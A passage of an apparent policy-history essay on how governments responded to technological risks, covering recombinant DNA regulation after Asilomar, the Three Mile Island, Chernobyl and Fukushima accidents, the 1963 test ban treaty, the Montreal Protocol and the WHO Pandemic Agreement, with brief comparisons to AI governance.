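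Kennedy's main bill of 1977, S. 1217, would have created a national commission to license laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* in *Reason*, a libertarian magazine that opposed the bill. Six of the commission's 11 members would have been non-biologists. Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that many researchers had themselves asked Congress that spring for uniform national rules, but they had not wanted this version. Sullivan noted at the time, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, that some of the people who had first raised the alarm now believed the work was safe and were lobbying against the strictest provisions.

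Universities also wanted a federal law to override stricter local ones. The Harvard Crimson's *Playing to Win* quotes a congressional aide who called Harvard's lobbying for this "extraordinarily aggressive." Environmental groups lobbied to keep local powers.

Burke Zimmerman, who worked on the House legislation, wrote in *The Recombinant DNA Act* that the relevant committees, the White House, NIH and most scientists all agreed that the NIH safety standards should apply to everyone. In his view, the 1977 bills failed to reach the floor because members buried them in amendments about minor procedures and because many scientists misunderstood administrative law. In 1978 his side offered a simpler bill, H.R. 11192, which would have extended the standards to private laboratories for two years. NIH director Donald Fredrickson endorsed it and it got through committee, but neither it nor S. 1217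 reached a floor vote.

The drug bill of 1933 had also stalled before the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, but no comparable disaster happened with recombinant DNA. An accident in 1977 or 1978 might well have produced a law quickly, since Congress had bills ready and disagreed little about the safety standards. Instead, by 1978 NIH had decided that its original rules were unnecessarily restrictive, and scientists had used the technique to produce human insulin. Spivak and colleagues suggest that demand for regulation was too weak to outweigh those benefits. People in Cambridge were plainly worried, but members of Congress seem to have faced no political consequences for letting the bills die.

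NIH loosened the guidelines in December 1978 and twice more in 1980. In July 1981 it exempted research with *E. coli* K-12, a weakened strain used in about 80% of studies. That year Baltimore and a colleague proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The NIH advisory committee eventually voted 17 to 3 for a milder plan that kept them mandatory for institutions that received NIH funding.

An accident of sorts happened on June 4, 1982, when a technician at the biotechnology company Biogen poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink in Cambridge. The company said the organism was not dangerous, and its president took samples from the sewers. City officials asked pointed questions, but Biogen still got its production plant, and Vellucci spoke at the ribbon-cutting.

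### Foresight or self-protection

Berg regards Asilomar as a success because the scientists raised the danger themselves, even though this hindered their own work, and the public trusted them for it. He says that researchers have since carried out hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented hazard to public health. Such a record is normally hard to interpret because the precautions may have prevented harm (the preparedness paradox). But NIH removed most of the precautions and still nobody found any harm, so the original danger was probably small.

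The precautions may still have been reasonable. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH advisory committee, argues in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir *The recombinant DNA controversy* (2001) that nobody in 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the risk. He estimates that the precautions delayed research by two or three years at most.

Critics see the Asilomar scientists as a small group protecting its freedom to work. In 1975 Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, told the participants in an open letter that decisions about recombinant DNA needed public participation. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that NIH would be regulating research it also paid for. Berg himself later wrote, in a remark quoted in *Trust in Science*, that researchers had feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions". The conference also left out biological weapons, gene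 therapy and genetically modified food. Berg replies that these were distant problems. He has some support on weapons, because the Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month after Asilomar, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*.

It is less clear that Asilomar headed off legislation. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* says Congress was preparing stringent rules in case the conference failed to agree, but Spivak and colleagues found that the only bill that year was Kennedy's proposal for a study commission, which came months after the conference. They think the NIH guidelines probably increased Congress's interest. The guidelines may later have weakened the case for a law by giving members who were tired of the dispute an alternative to legislation.

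Berg's claim about trust is also doubtful, at least near the laboratories. When the Genetics Institute, a company, tried to open in Somerville, next to Cambridge, in 1981, an alderman asked how residents should feel about the work if it had frightened scientists five years before. The city refused a permit. By then most scientists had stopped worrying, but residents had not taken part in the discussions that reassured the scientists. Asilomar's closed process produced working rules quickly, which Congress failed to do. But the Cambridge board is a strong reason to doubt that involving the public would have stopped the research.

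### What made it possible, and the comparison with AI

The field was small and mostly federally funded, so researchers who ignored the guidelines risked losing their grants. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried without authorisation to treat two patients with recombinant DNA. NIH penalised him on his existing grants and made new ones harder for him to get for three years.

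Commercial money was scarce in 1975, but scientists from Merck, General Electric and Searle attended the Asilomar conference, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. Walters reports that industry's spending on health research rose from $6.2 billion in 1986 to $18.6 billion in 1995, overtaking federal spending. Berg doubts that the Asilomar model would settle newer disputes in biology, partly because economic self-interest now plays a larger role in them.

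Biogen wanted local rules on recombinant DNA. When the company chose to locate in Cambridge in 1980, it found that the city had repealed its ordinance by mistake, and it helped negotiate a new one. It preferred known requirements to the risk that angry neighbours would close a plant after it had spent millions of dollars. By 2024, about ninety communities in Greater Boston had rules on recombinant DNA.

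Several writers have compared Asilomar with AI. Katja Grace wrote a case study of the conference that considers factors including the size of the field, commercial involvement and the threat of legislation. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) cites her work for two similarities: both groups worried about fairly novel risks from a new technology, and both found those risks complicated to reason about. Some leaders of the AI race are also calling for a slowdown, as the biologists did. *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (Fountain, 2026) describes the obstacle as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. The biologists of 1974 faced a mild version of this problem, since a rival who broke the pause stood to gain a publication more than large profits.

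Writers on AI policy draw opposite lessons from the case. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) presents it as a success for self-regulation, in which industry adopted good practices before government rules arrived. That gets the history wrong, because hardly any industry existed when NIH issued its guidelines. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) uses lessons from biotechnology to criticise the Asilomar AI principles, guidelines that the non-profit Future of Life Institute named after the same place.

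*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the recombinant DNA case to argue that strict controls need not stop progress, and the record supports this. However, AI companies do not depend on a public funder as the biologists depended on NIH. The paper also cites a proposal by Lennart Heim and colleagues to have companies that rent out computing power keep records and enforce rules. This would again give regulators a small number of organisations to work through, but those companies earn money from the activity they would be policing.

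## Nuclear reactor accidents and the different policies that followed

Several governments learned of each nuclear accident at about the same time but responded differently, which allows a comparison that poisoned medicines and recombinant DNA do not. After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, Italy gave up nuclear power while France kept expanding it. After the meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011, Germany shut 7 of its 17 reactors within days, while Britain kept its plans to build new ones.

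### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from a reactor. Control room instruments indicated that the valve had closed. The operators thought the reactor had enough water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* gives an average extra radiation dose of about 1 millirem for the two million people nearby, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray. Researchers found no detectable health effects.

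Public support for nuclear power fell sharply after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 and then partly recovered. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviews more than forty polls from the months after the accident. Before the accident, Americans who favoured building more plants outnumbered opponents by 26 percentage points. Their lead fell to 1 point just afterwards and recovered to 19 by August. Opponents led for a while that autumn, when a presidential commission published its report on the accident, but by January 1980 supporters were ahead again by 12 points.

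The answers also depended heavily on the question asked. Between 67% and 75% of people approved of a pause on new plants until safety questions were settled, but only 21% to 26% objected to more licences if the government required better safety standards. Politicians could therefore have cited these polls to support either stopping or continuing construction.

The accident's long-term effect on opinion is less clear. In *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, the sociologist Eugene Rosa writes that the public became ambivalent after Three Mile Island and firmly opposed after Chernobyl. But IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* reports that Rosa's analysis of 26 years of polls found that opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s, during the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect. In March 1999, 60% of Americans opposed building more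 plants. Gallup (2019) found them split 49% to 49% on the slightly different question of whether to use nuclear energy at all.

Rosa notes that people still brought up Three Mile Island unprompted when psychologists asked them about nuclear power. The accident hurt nobody, but it probably became a lasting symbol because people took it as a sign of what could happen next. Slovic argued in his 1987 review that a small accident in a poorly understood technology can alarm people more than a train wreck that kills many, because everyone understands trains. The early polls fit his explanation. Between 50% and 75% of respondents rejected the idea that the accident was a freak event, and in the Washington area about half thought a much worse one was at least somewhat likely. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown, had opened twelve days before the accident.

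Accounts of the policy result also differ. Birkland found that the Three Mile Island accident led to less policy change than the Exxon Valdez oil spill did. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a public that successfully demanded legislation. The NRC lists sweeping changes, including better operator training and instruments, emergency drills several times a year, and at least two inspectors living near every plant. The NRC already had the power to make most of these changes without a new law. The FDA had no comparable power over new drugs in 1937, so Congress had to act for that year's drug disaster to have much effect.

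The long halt in American reactor orders began in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, and lasted about thirty years, though people often blame the accident for it. Hultman and Koomey calculate that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident, when the industry already faced serious economic problems.

### Chernobyl and the lettuces of Strasbourg

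A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on April 26, 1986. It burned for about ten days and spread radioactive material across Europe. Soviet authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people that year. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months. International agencies later projected up to 4,000 eventual cancer deaths among the most exposed people, and some other estimates are much higher.

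Western Europeans could not see or feel the radiation, so they depended on officials and journalists to tell them how dangerous it was. In Kehl, on the German side of the Rhine, the authorities told children to keep off the grass, and farmers left their lettuces unharvested. Across the bridge in Strasbourg, French officials said very similar lettuces were harmless.

In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak counted the anti-nuclear protests reported by a national newspaper in each of four countries. Protests surged in Germany, rose slightly in France and Switzerland, and did not increase in the Netherlands. Average radiation doses were higher in Germany than in France, but contamination varied so much from place to place that nobody could compare the countries reliably in the first weeks.

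The countries differed more in their political situation when the news arrived. German campaigners were already fighting a nuclear reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, and 80,000 people had demonstrated there less than a month before the explosion. The Social Democrats, the main opposition party, had turned against the plant in 1984, and after Chernobyl they called for an end to nuclear power within ten years. The federal government said there was no acute danger, but state and local authorities closed playgrounds and banned fresh vegetables.

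The French anti-nuclear movement had shrunk after the Socialists took office in 1981, and every major party still supported nuclear power. In the Netherlands, the government was about to choose sites for two new plants, which might have given protesters a target. With an election weeks away, it postponed the decision, and the few rallies that followed drew a few dozen people each.

The table uses figures from Koopmans and Duyvendak. The margin is the percentage of people who considered the risks of nuclear power unacceptable minus the percentage who considered it worthwhile, so a positive number means opponents outnumbered supporters. The last column compares nuclear power's share of electricity in 1988 with the share governments had planned in 1974.

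| Country | Margin against, 1978 | Margin against, 1987 | Share of plan achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | −24 | +46 | 0% |
| Britain | −32 | +1 | 44% |
| Germany | +11 | +19 | 72% |
| France | +2 | −3 | 103% |

In 1978, opponents of nuclear power slightly outnumbered supporters in France and were far outnumbered in Italy, yet France built its reactors and Italy abandoned its own. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that opinion mostly followed policy, with people coming to accept nuclear power where they saw no chance of stopping it. But two surveys nine years apart cannot show whether opinion or policy changed first, especially since the later survey followed Chernobyl. Britain also fits the pattern poorly. Opinion there moved 33 points against nuclear power, but Britain fell short of its plans mainly because of problems inside the industry, and the government approved a new reactor, Sizewell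 B, in March 1987.

Italians voted that November on narrow questions about nuclear power, such as whether the national government could override a town that refused a plant. The ballot did not include closing the country's reactors, but politicians treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power. Giving it up was also fairly easy for Italy, which had four operating plants and had never got as much as 5% of its electricity from them. France, by comparison, was getting 70% of its electricity from reactors by 1988.

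### A duty to report

The Soviet government said nothing in public about Chernobyl until April 28, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the contamination. On September 26, five months after the explosion, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions. The Convention on Early Notification requires a government to report without delay any accident that could send a significant release of radiation across a border. The government must tell the IAEA and any country that may be affected the time, place and nature of the accident. The Convention on Assistance sets up a way for governments to request help. Those that receive a request must quickly say whether they can help, but they do not have to agree.

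The negotiators could build on voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. As with American drug law, the disaster helped turn existing proposals into law. The notification convention took effect in October 1986 and the assistance convention the following February.

Both conventions responded to the Soviet silence and the confusion that followed more than to the faults of the reactor. Governments could accept a duty to report fairly easily, because it required little of them unless they had an accident, and each wanted warnings from its neighbours. Binding limits on reactors would have let other countries influence their electricity supply and a prestigious industry, at a time when governments disagreed about whether to have nuclear power at all. The duty to report does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, which governments may disclose if they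 choose. Countries did not adopt a Convention on Nuclear Safety until 1994, and it relies on governments reviewing one another's reports, whereas the test-ban treaty of 1963 had prohibited certain nuclear tests outright.

### Fukushima and the German phase-out

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan, leaving nearly 20,000 people dead or missing and cutting off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Three of its reactors melted down. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a 2019 research brief by the economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, reported no deaths directly attributable to radiation, a projected eventual total of 130 radiation deaths, and an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation.

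Germany had decided to give up nuclear power long before Fukushima. In 2002, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens banned new plants and limited the lifetimes of existing ones. Chancellor Angela Merkel's conservative government extended those lifetimes in 2010. The Fukushima accident led her to reverse that decision only months later, and parliament set 2022 as the deadline for closing the last plants.

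*Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions* (Meyer and Schoen, 2015) used surveys from before and after the Fukushima accident to examine Merkel's reasons for changing nuclear policy. Up to 40% of Germans wanted to keep using nuclear power in 2009 and 2010, but only about 10% did after the accident. The later surveys added the option of closing the plants as fast as possible, but this should mainly have attracted people who already wanted a phase-out, so most of the fall was probably real. Supporters of Merkel's own Christian Democrats changed their minds more than any other group.

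In May, 72% of Germans said her conversion was not credible, but about 60% of Christian Democrat supporters found it credible, compared with about 12% of opposition supporters. Meyer and Schoen estimated how far the party would have been from its voters if it had kept its old position. They conclude that the reversal won few new votes but stopped existing supporters from leaving.

The Christian Democrats were in immediate danger of losing those voters. Sixteen days after the earthquake, they lost power in Baden-Württemberg, which they had governed for nearly six decades, and a Green politician became premier. *The impact of the Fukushima nuclear accident on European energy policy* contrasts Germany with Britain and points to Germany's upcoming elections, heavier media coverage, growing trust in renewable energy and history of anti-nuclear protest. It also suggests that Germans felt culturally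 closer to the Japanese than the British did, which is much harder to test.

British politicians had less to fear because both main parties supported nuclear power and the industry had promoted it since 2003 as a way to limit climate change, as Dei, Locatelli and colleagues describe in *Same events, different trajectories*. In France, the state owned most of the industry and had long presented nuclear power as essential to national independence. Dei and colleagues also blame direct democracy for letting public fear decide policy in Germany and Italy. This explanation fits Italy, where voters rejected a planned return to nuclear power in a second referendum in June 2011, but not Germany, where parliament made the decisions without a national vote.

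Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, compared 12 democracies over the two years after the accident. They suggest, as a hypothesis for further research, that policy is more likely to change when intense protest matches wider public opinion and has the backing of major political allies. The hypothesis fits Germany well.

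German opposition to nuclear power after Fukushima later weakened. Russia cut gas supplies after invading Ukraine in 2022, and the German government let the last three reactors run a few months past their deadline, until April 2023. Polls in 2024 and 2025 found majorities in favour of returning to nuclear power, but the reactors remained closed. In early 2025, Italy's government adopted a law to prepare for new kinds of reactor.

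### Did governments overreact?

Closing a reactor removes one danger, but something else has to supply the electricity. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, uses hourly power plant data to estimate that coal plants and imports made up most of the difference as Germany shut more than half of its nuclear capacity. It puts the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths linked to air pollution. An earlier version, quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), put those deaths at about 1,100 a year.

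Jarvis and colleagues argue that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that a severe accident would cost €500 billion. To justify spending €3 billion to €8 billion a year, the closed reactors would need a yearly chance of such an accident of at least

3 ÷ 500 = 0.6% to 8 ÷ 500 = 1.6%,

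or one accident every 60 to 170 years. By 2011, the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years in total, with two accidents that released large amounts of radiation, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, a group of ten reactors would have one about every 725 years. Two accidents are too few to give a reliable rate, and a costlier accident would change the answer, but the gap is wide.

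Evidence from Japan is similar. Neidell and colleagues found that electricity prices rose when fossil fuels replaced nuclear power, and that people then used less energy and more of them died in very cold weather. In 2019 they estimated that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident. The abstract of a revised version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, keeps the finding about cold weather but omits the comparison. About nine in ten of the accident deaths in their research brief came from the evacuation. The evacuation was also a response to the danger, but officials had to order it before they knew how much radiation would escape.

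Defenders of the German phase-out can reply that the deaths came from burning coal, and that Germany could have closed coal plants first or built renewables faster. They can add that the 2002 law would have closed the reactors on a broadly similar schedule. Jarvis and colleagues estimate the costs of closing reactors at all, so most of those costs result from a policy that Germans had debated for decades, and a smaller part from alarm over Fukushima. The policy's long history is a good answer to the charge of panic, but it does less to justify the order in which Germany closed its plants, since the country was still burning coal when the last reactors shut down.

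## Treaties on nuclear fallout, ozone and pandemics

Germany could close its reactors on its own, but fallout, ozone loss and epidemics cross borders, so a country that wants protection from them has to persuade other countries to change what they do. Governments have reached agreements on all three, after very different amounts of harm. They signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, nine years after fallout from a hydrogen bomb sickened a Japanese fishing crew. They signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer in 1987, before anyone could show that ozone loss had injured a person. Member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement in 2025, after COVID-19 had killed millions, but as of December 2026 countries still cannot sign it.

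### The Lucky Dragon

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, on Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its planners expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, about a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) describes how fallout sickened people on nearby atolls and American forces evacuated 236 of them. Ash also fell on the 23 crew members of the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese boat fishing 14 miles outside the US Navy's danger zone.

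The American government had said only that it would hold tests in the Pacific that year, but the secret came out when the boat returned to port on March 14. Later research estimated the crew's dose at 290 roentgens, about 74 times the 3.9-roentgen limit that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American weapons programme, set for its own staff. One crewman, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September of a liver illness that the radiation may have worsened.

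The accident nearly fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, and the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, soon called for a "standstill agreement" on testing. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea by the end of April, arguing that the United States was ahead and that the Soviet Union could use a pause to catch up and then break the agreement. The United States kept testing, enlarged the danger zone tenfold and paid Japan $2 million. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958.

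American opinion changed faster than American policy. Support for a test ban rose from 20% in 1954 to 63% in 1957, but the issue was not very salient to voters. The Democrat Adlai Stevenson ran for president in 1956 on a platform that included a test ban, and he lost heavily to Dwight Eisenhower that November. Voters had many other reasons to prefer Eisenhower, but the result gave him little reason to think the issue would lose him votes.

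### Strontium in baby teeth

Nuclear bombs that explode in the atmosphere scatter strontium-90, a radioactive metal that the body absorbs much as it absorbs calcium. It falls on grass, passes into cows' milk and settles in children's bones and teeth. Starting in the late 1950s, scientists and volunteers in St. Louis collected baby teeth and measured the strontium in them. They found a marked build-up, and their results strengthened public support for ending atmospheric tests.

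Parents could understand what the teeth meant without any child falling ill. DeLeo and colleagues distinguish focusing events from indicators, which are measurements that show a problem changing over time. The teeth were an unusually vivid indicator. The danger also had the qualities that Slovic found make a risk frightening, since it was invisible, delayed and impossible for families to refuse.

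The AEC denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, though its own internal studies raised questions about contaminated food. According to Burr and Montford, a government study completed in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States, though nobody can identify which deaths those were. Campaigners in the 1950s could point to one dead fisherman and a growing number of measurements, which concerned far more families than his death did.

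### A pause that did not last

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a round of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing. This was awkward for Eisenhower, who had complained to his advisers in 1954 that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that the United States would lose its allies if it kept testing.

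Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as 1 kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to 5 kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to halt tests for a year if the other nuclear powers did the same. The moratorium and the treaty talks began that autumn.

The negotiations then stalled over underground tests, which can look like small earthquakes on a seismograph. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, while the Soviets expected the inspectors to be spies. Early in 1959 the Americans announced new data suggesting that many more earthquakes would resemble tests than the Geneva scientists had assumed, which seemed to make more inspections necessary.

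According to Burr and Montford, the new data were wrong because Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. The analysts' work was so secret that several years passed before anyone found the error. Correcting it sooner might have narrowed the dispute but would probably not have ended it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country's position was.

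By the spring of 1960 the two sides had nearly agreed on a partial ban. Then the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane on May 1, and the summit where leaders might have settled the remaining points collapsed. The Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. President Kennedy ordered underground tests within weeks and atmospheric tests the following spring. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Fear of fallout had helped produce the unwritten pause in testing, but it was not enough to sustain the pause when both militaries wanted it to end.

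### The Cuban missile crisis and the treaty of 1963

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. After thirteen days Khrushchev agreed, in return for a public promise that the United States would not invade Cuba and a private one that it would remove its own missiles from Turkey. The crisis killed very few people, but it came closer to nuclear war than the public knew at the time. American officials learned only decades later that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion.

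On October 30, just after the two countries had come close to nuclear war, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy proposing a treaty to end all nuclear tests. But negotiators again failed to agree on how many inspections a complete ban would require. The Americans, who had long asked for 20 a year, came down to between 8 and 10, and Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. Khrushchev offered 2 or 3, then withdrew the offer in April 1963.

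The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could accept a narrower treaty because it had already been proposed years earlier. The United States had offered a ban that left out underground tests in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev had rejected it each time. He changed his mind after Kennedy called for an easing of the Cold War in a speech in June 1963. Negotiators met in Moscow in July, and the three governments signed the treaty on August 5. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, after the Joint Chiefs had obtained conditions on future testing and better monitoring.

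Fallout and the problem of inspection both help explain what the treaty banned. Atmospheric tests spread the most fallout, and they were also the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory, so a ban on them would calm the public without requiring inspectors. Fallout does less to explain why the treaty came in 1963, since people had feared it for nine years. The missile crisis explains the date better, because it gave both leaders a reason to want an agreement soon, but it had little influence on the treaty's content. A separate agreement that June dealt most directly with the crisis by setting up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow.

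Both superpowers also had selfish reasons to sign. Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s and worried most about China, while the Soviets worried about West Germany. W. Averell Harriman, who negotiated for the United States, believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as a country that refused to cooperate. *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr, 2010) notes that American officials since Eisenhower had seen a complete ban as vital for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. A partial ban was less effective for that purpose, but it required the superpowers to give up much less because they could keep developing weapons through underground tests.

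The interests of the great powers therefore seem to have set the limits of the treaty. Public fear made some restriction attractive and the missile crisis made it urgent, but neither was enough to secure one that would have seriously slowed the arms race. Still, without the fear of fallout, it is hard to see why two governments that wanted to keep testing would have accepted a more expensive way of doing it.

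The three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere. France, which refused to sign, held 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific, and China held 22 more after its first explosion in 1964. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* explains that the treaty allowed underground tests only if the debris stayed inside the testing country's borders. Radioactive gas still sometimes crossed borders, and the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) reports that the superpowers tacitly agreed to keep their disagreements about these leaks secret.

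The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. The treaty also deprived campaigners of their best evidence, because once the fallout had largely stopped, parents had less reason to worry about the tests that continued underground. The movement for a complete ban revived only as the Cold War ended. Governments signed a comprehensive treaty in 1996, but Republicans in the US Senate blocked it.

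### A theory about spray cans

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a hypothesis about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms (Cl), which destroy ozone (O₃) in two steps:

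Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom, which can then react with another ozone molecule, so one atom can destroy many thousands. Because ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, losing it would cause more skin cancer. When Molina and Rowland published, nobody had measured any loss of ozone.

Even so, American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), and in 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs from nearly all spray cans. The ban was anticipatory, based on a laboratory finding and a calculation. It was also cheap, since companies could switch to other propellants and shoppers could buy roll-on deodorant. Other uses of CFCs, which were harder to replace, continued. The European Community did less, freezing its CFC production capacity and cutting the use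 of CFCs in aerosols by 30%.

About twenty countries signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985. It committed them to do research and share information, but they could not agree on limits for CFCs. That May, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s, which no model had predicted. Satellite data showed that the loss extended over most of Antarctica, and journalists and scientists began to call it the ozone hole.

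In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It froze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then required a 20% cut and, by the end of the 1990s, a 50% cut. Developing countries got ten extra years. Members also had to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made it harder for those countries to profit by supplying everyone else.

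### Did the hole move the negotiators?

Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, writes in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that negotiators based the Montreal Protocol on models of gradual global ozone loss, although many people remember it as a response to the ozone hole. In 1987 scientists still disagreed about whether chlorine or unusual weather had caused the hole, so the delegates left it aside. The strongest evidence against CFCs came from research flights over Antarctica that August and September, and scientists announced the results about two weeks after the signing. In Benedick's view, governments had accepted real costs to prevent a danger they could not yet prove.

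The political scientist Karen Litfin disputes this in *Ozone Discourses* (1994). She argues that the hole influenced the negotiators even though they kept it out of their formal discussions, because it made precaution seem reasonable. The models had missed a huge loss of ozone, so it was harder to rely on their forecasts of small losses elsewhere.

The order of events fits Litfin's argument, since governments that had refused all limits in March 1985 accepted large cuts thirty months later. But other things changed in those months. An environmental group had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to make it consider further rules, and the settlement gave the agency a deadline. CFC production was growing again, and a large international scientific assessment projected serious ozone losses if the growth continued.

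Sunstein's rival explanation is that the United States had calculated that it would gain enormously. The table gives the EPA's estimates to 2165, as he reports them, in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parties carry out the protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| The United States acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |

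Most of the benefit came from preventing deaths from skin cancer. The second row matters more for explaining the treaty. Countries often hesitate to cut pollution because they pay the full cost while others share the benefit. But the United States could expect about $65 of benefit for each dollar spent (1,373 ÷ 21), even if no other country acted. It therefore had little reason to wait, and it had good reason to push other countries to act because their cooperation would more than double its gains.

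Estimates that span nearly two centuries depend heavily on assumptions, including the value that analysts put on a life, but these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten and still favour the protocol. A stronger objection is that European governments resisted deep cuts even though their citizens could get skin cancer too. Some of Reagan's officials also opposed the treaty. People in government still had to be willing to produce a favourable calculation and act on it.

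Industry had also become less opposed to regulation. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had put aside its research on substitutes in the early 1980s. In 1986 it supported international limits and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them. A treaty would create that market and stop European competitors from selling the older, cheaper chemicals. Some Europeans suspected that DuPont already had its substitutes and wanted a treaty for commercial advantage, but Benedick rejects this.

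Costs and substitutes explain the terms of the 1987 Montreal Protocol better than the ozone hole does. They account for who led, who resisted and why governments agreed to a 50% cut instead of a complete ban. The hole may have made delegates more willing to act on uncertain science, as Litfin argues, but that is hard to measure.

The ozone hole had a much clearer effect on what happened next. In March 1988 an expert panel linked the hole to CFCs and reported that ozone had also declined over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed in London to end production by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. They could do this without a new treaty because the protocol already required them to review its limits as the science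 changed. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol. In an assessment published in 2023, scientists expected the ozone over Antarctica to recover by about 2066.

Governments tightened these rules in response to damage to the atmosphere, without waiting for anyone to link a particular patient's skin cancer to the ozone hole, which nobody could do at the time.

### After COVID-19

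COVID-19 killed up to 20 million people and wiped out $13 trillion of economic output, according to a letter by Brazil's president and the head of WHO, reported in Global Issues' *WHO and Brazil urge world leaders to finalise Pandemic Agreement* (2026). If governments did more to prevent a repeat of larger disasters, the pandemic treaty should be the strongest of the three.

DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19 took over the agenda of Congress and the news media. But they argue that it does not meet the classic definition of a focusing event, because experts had expected a pandemic, this one spread over months, and it harmed people generally rather than an identifiable place or group.

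Negotiating the pandemic treaty also took longer than a policy window usually stays open. Governments decided in December 2021 to start negotiating. WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025) records that member states adopted the agreement by consensus on May 20, 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began. In a committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against, and 11 abstained, including Russia, Italy and Iran.

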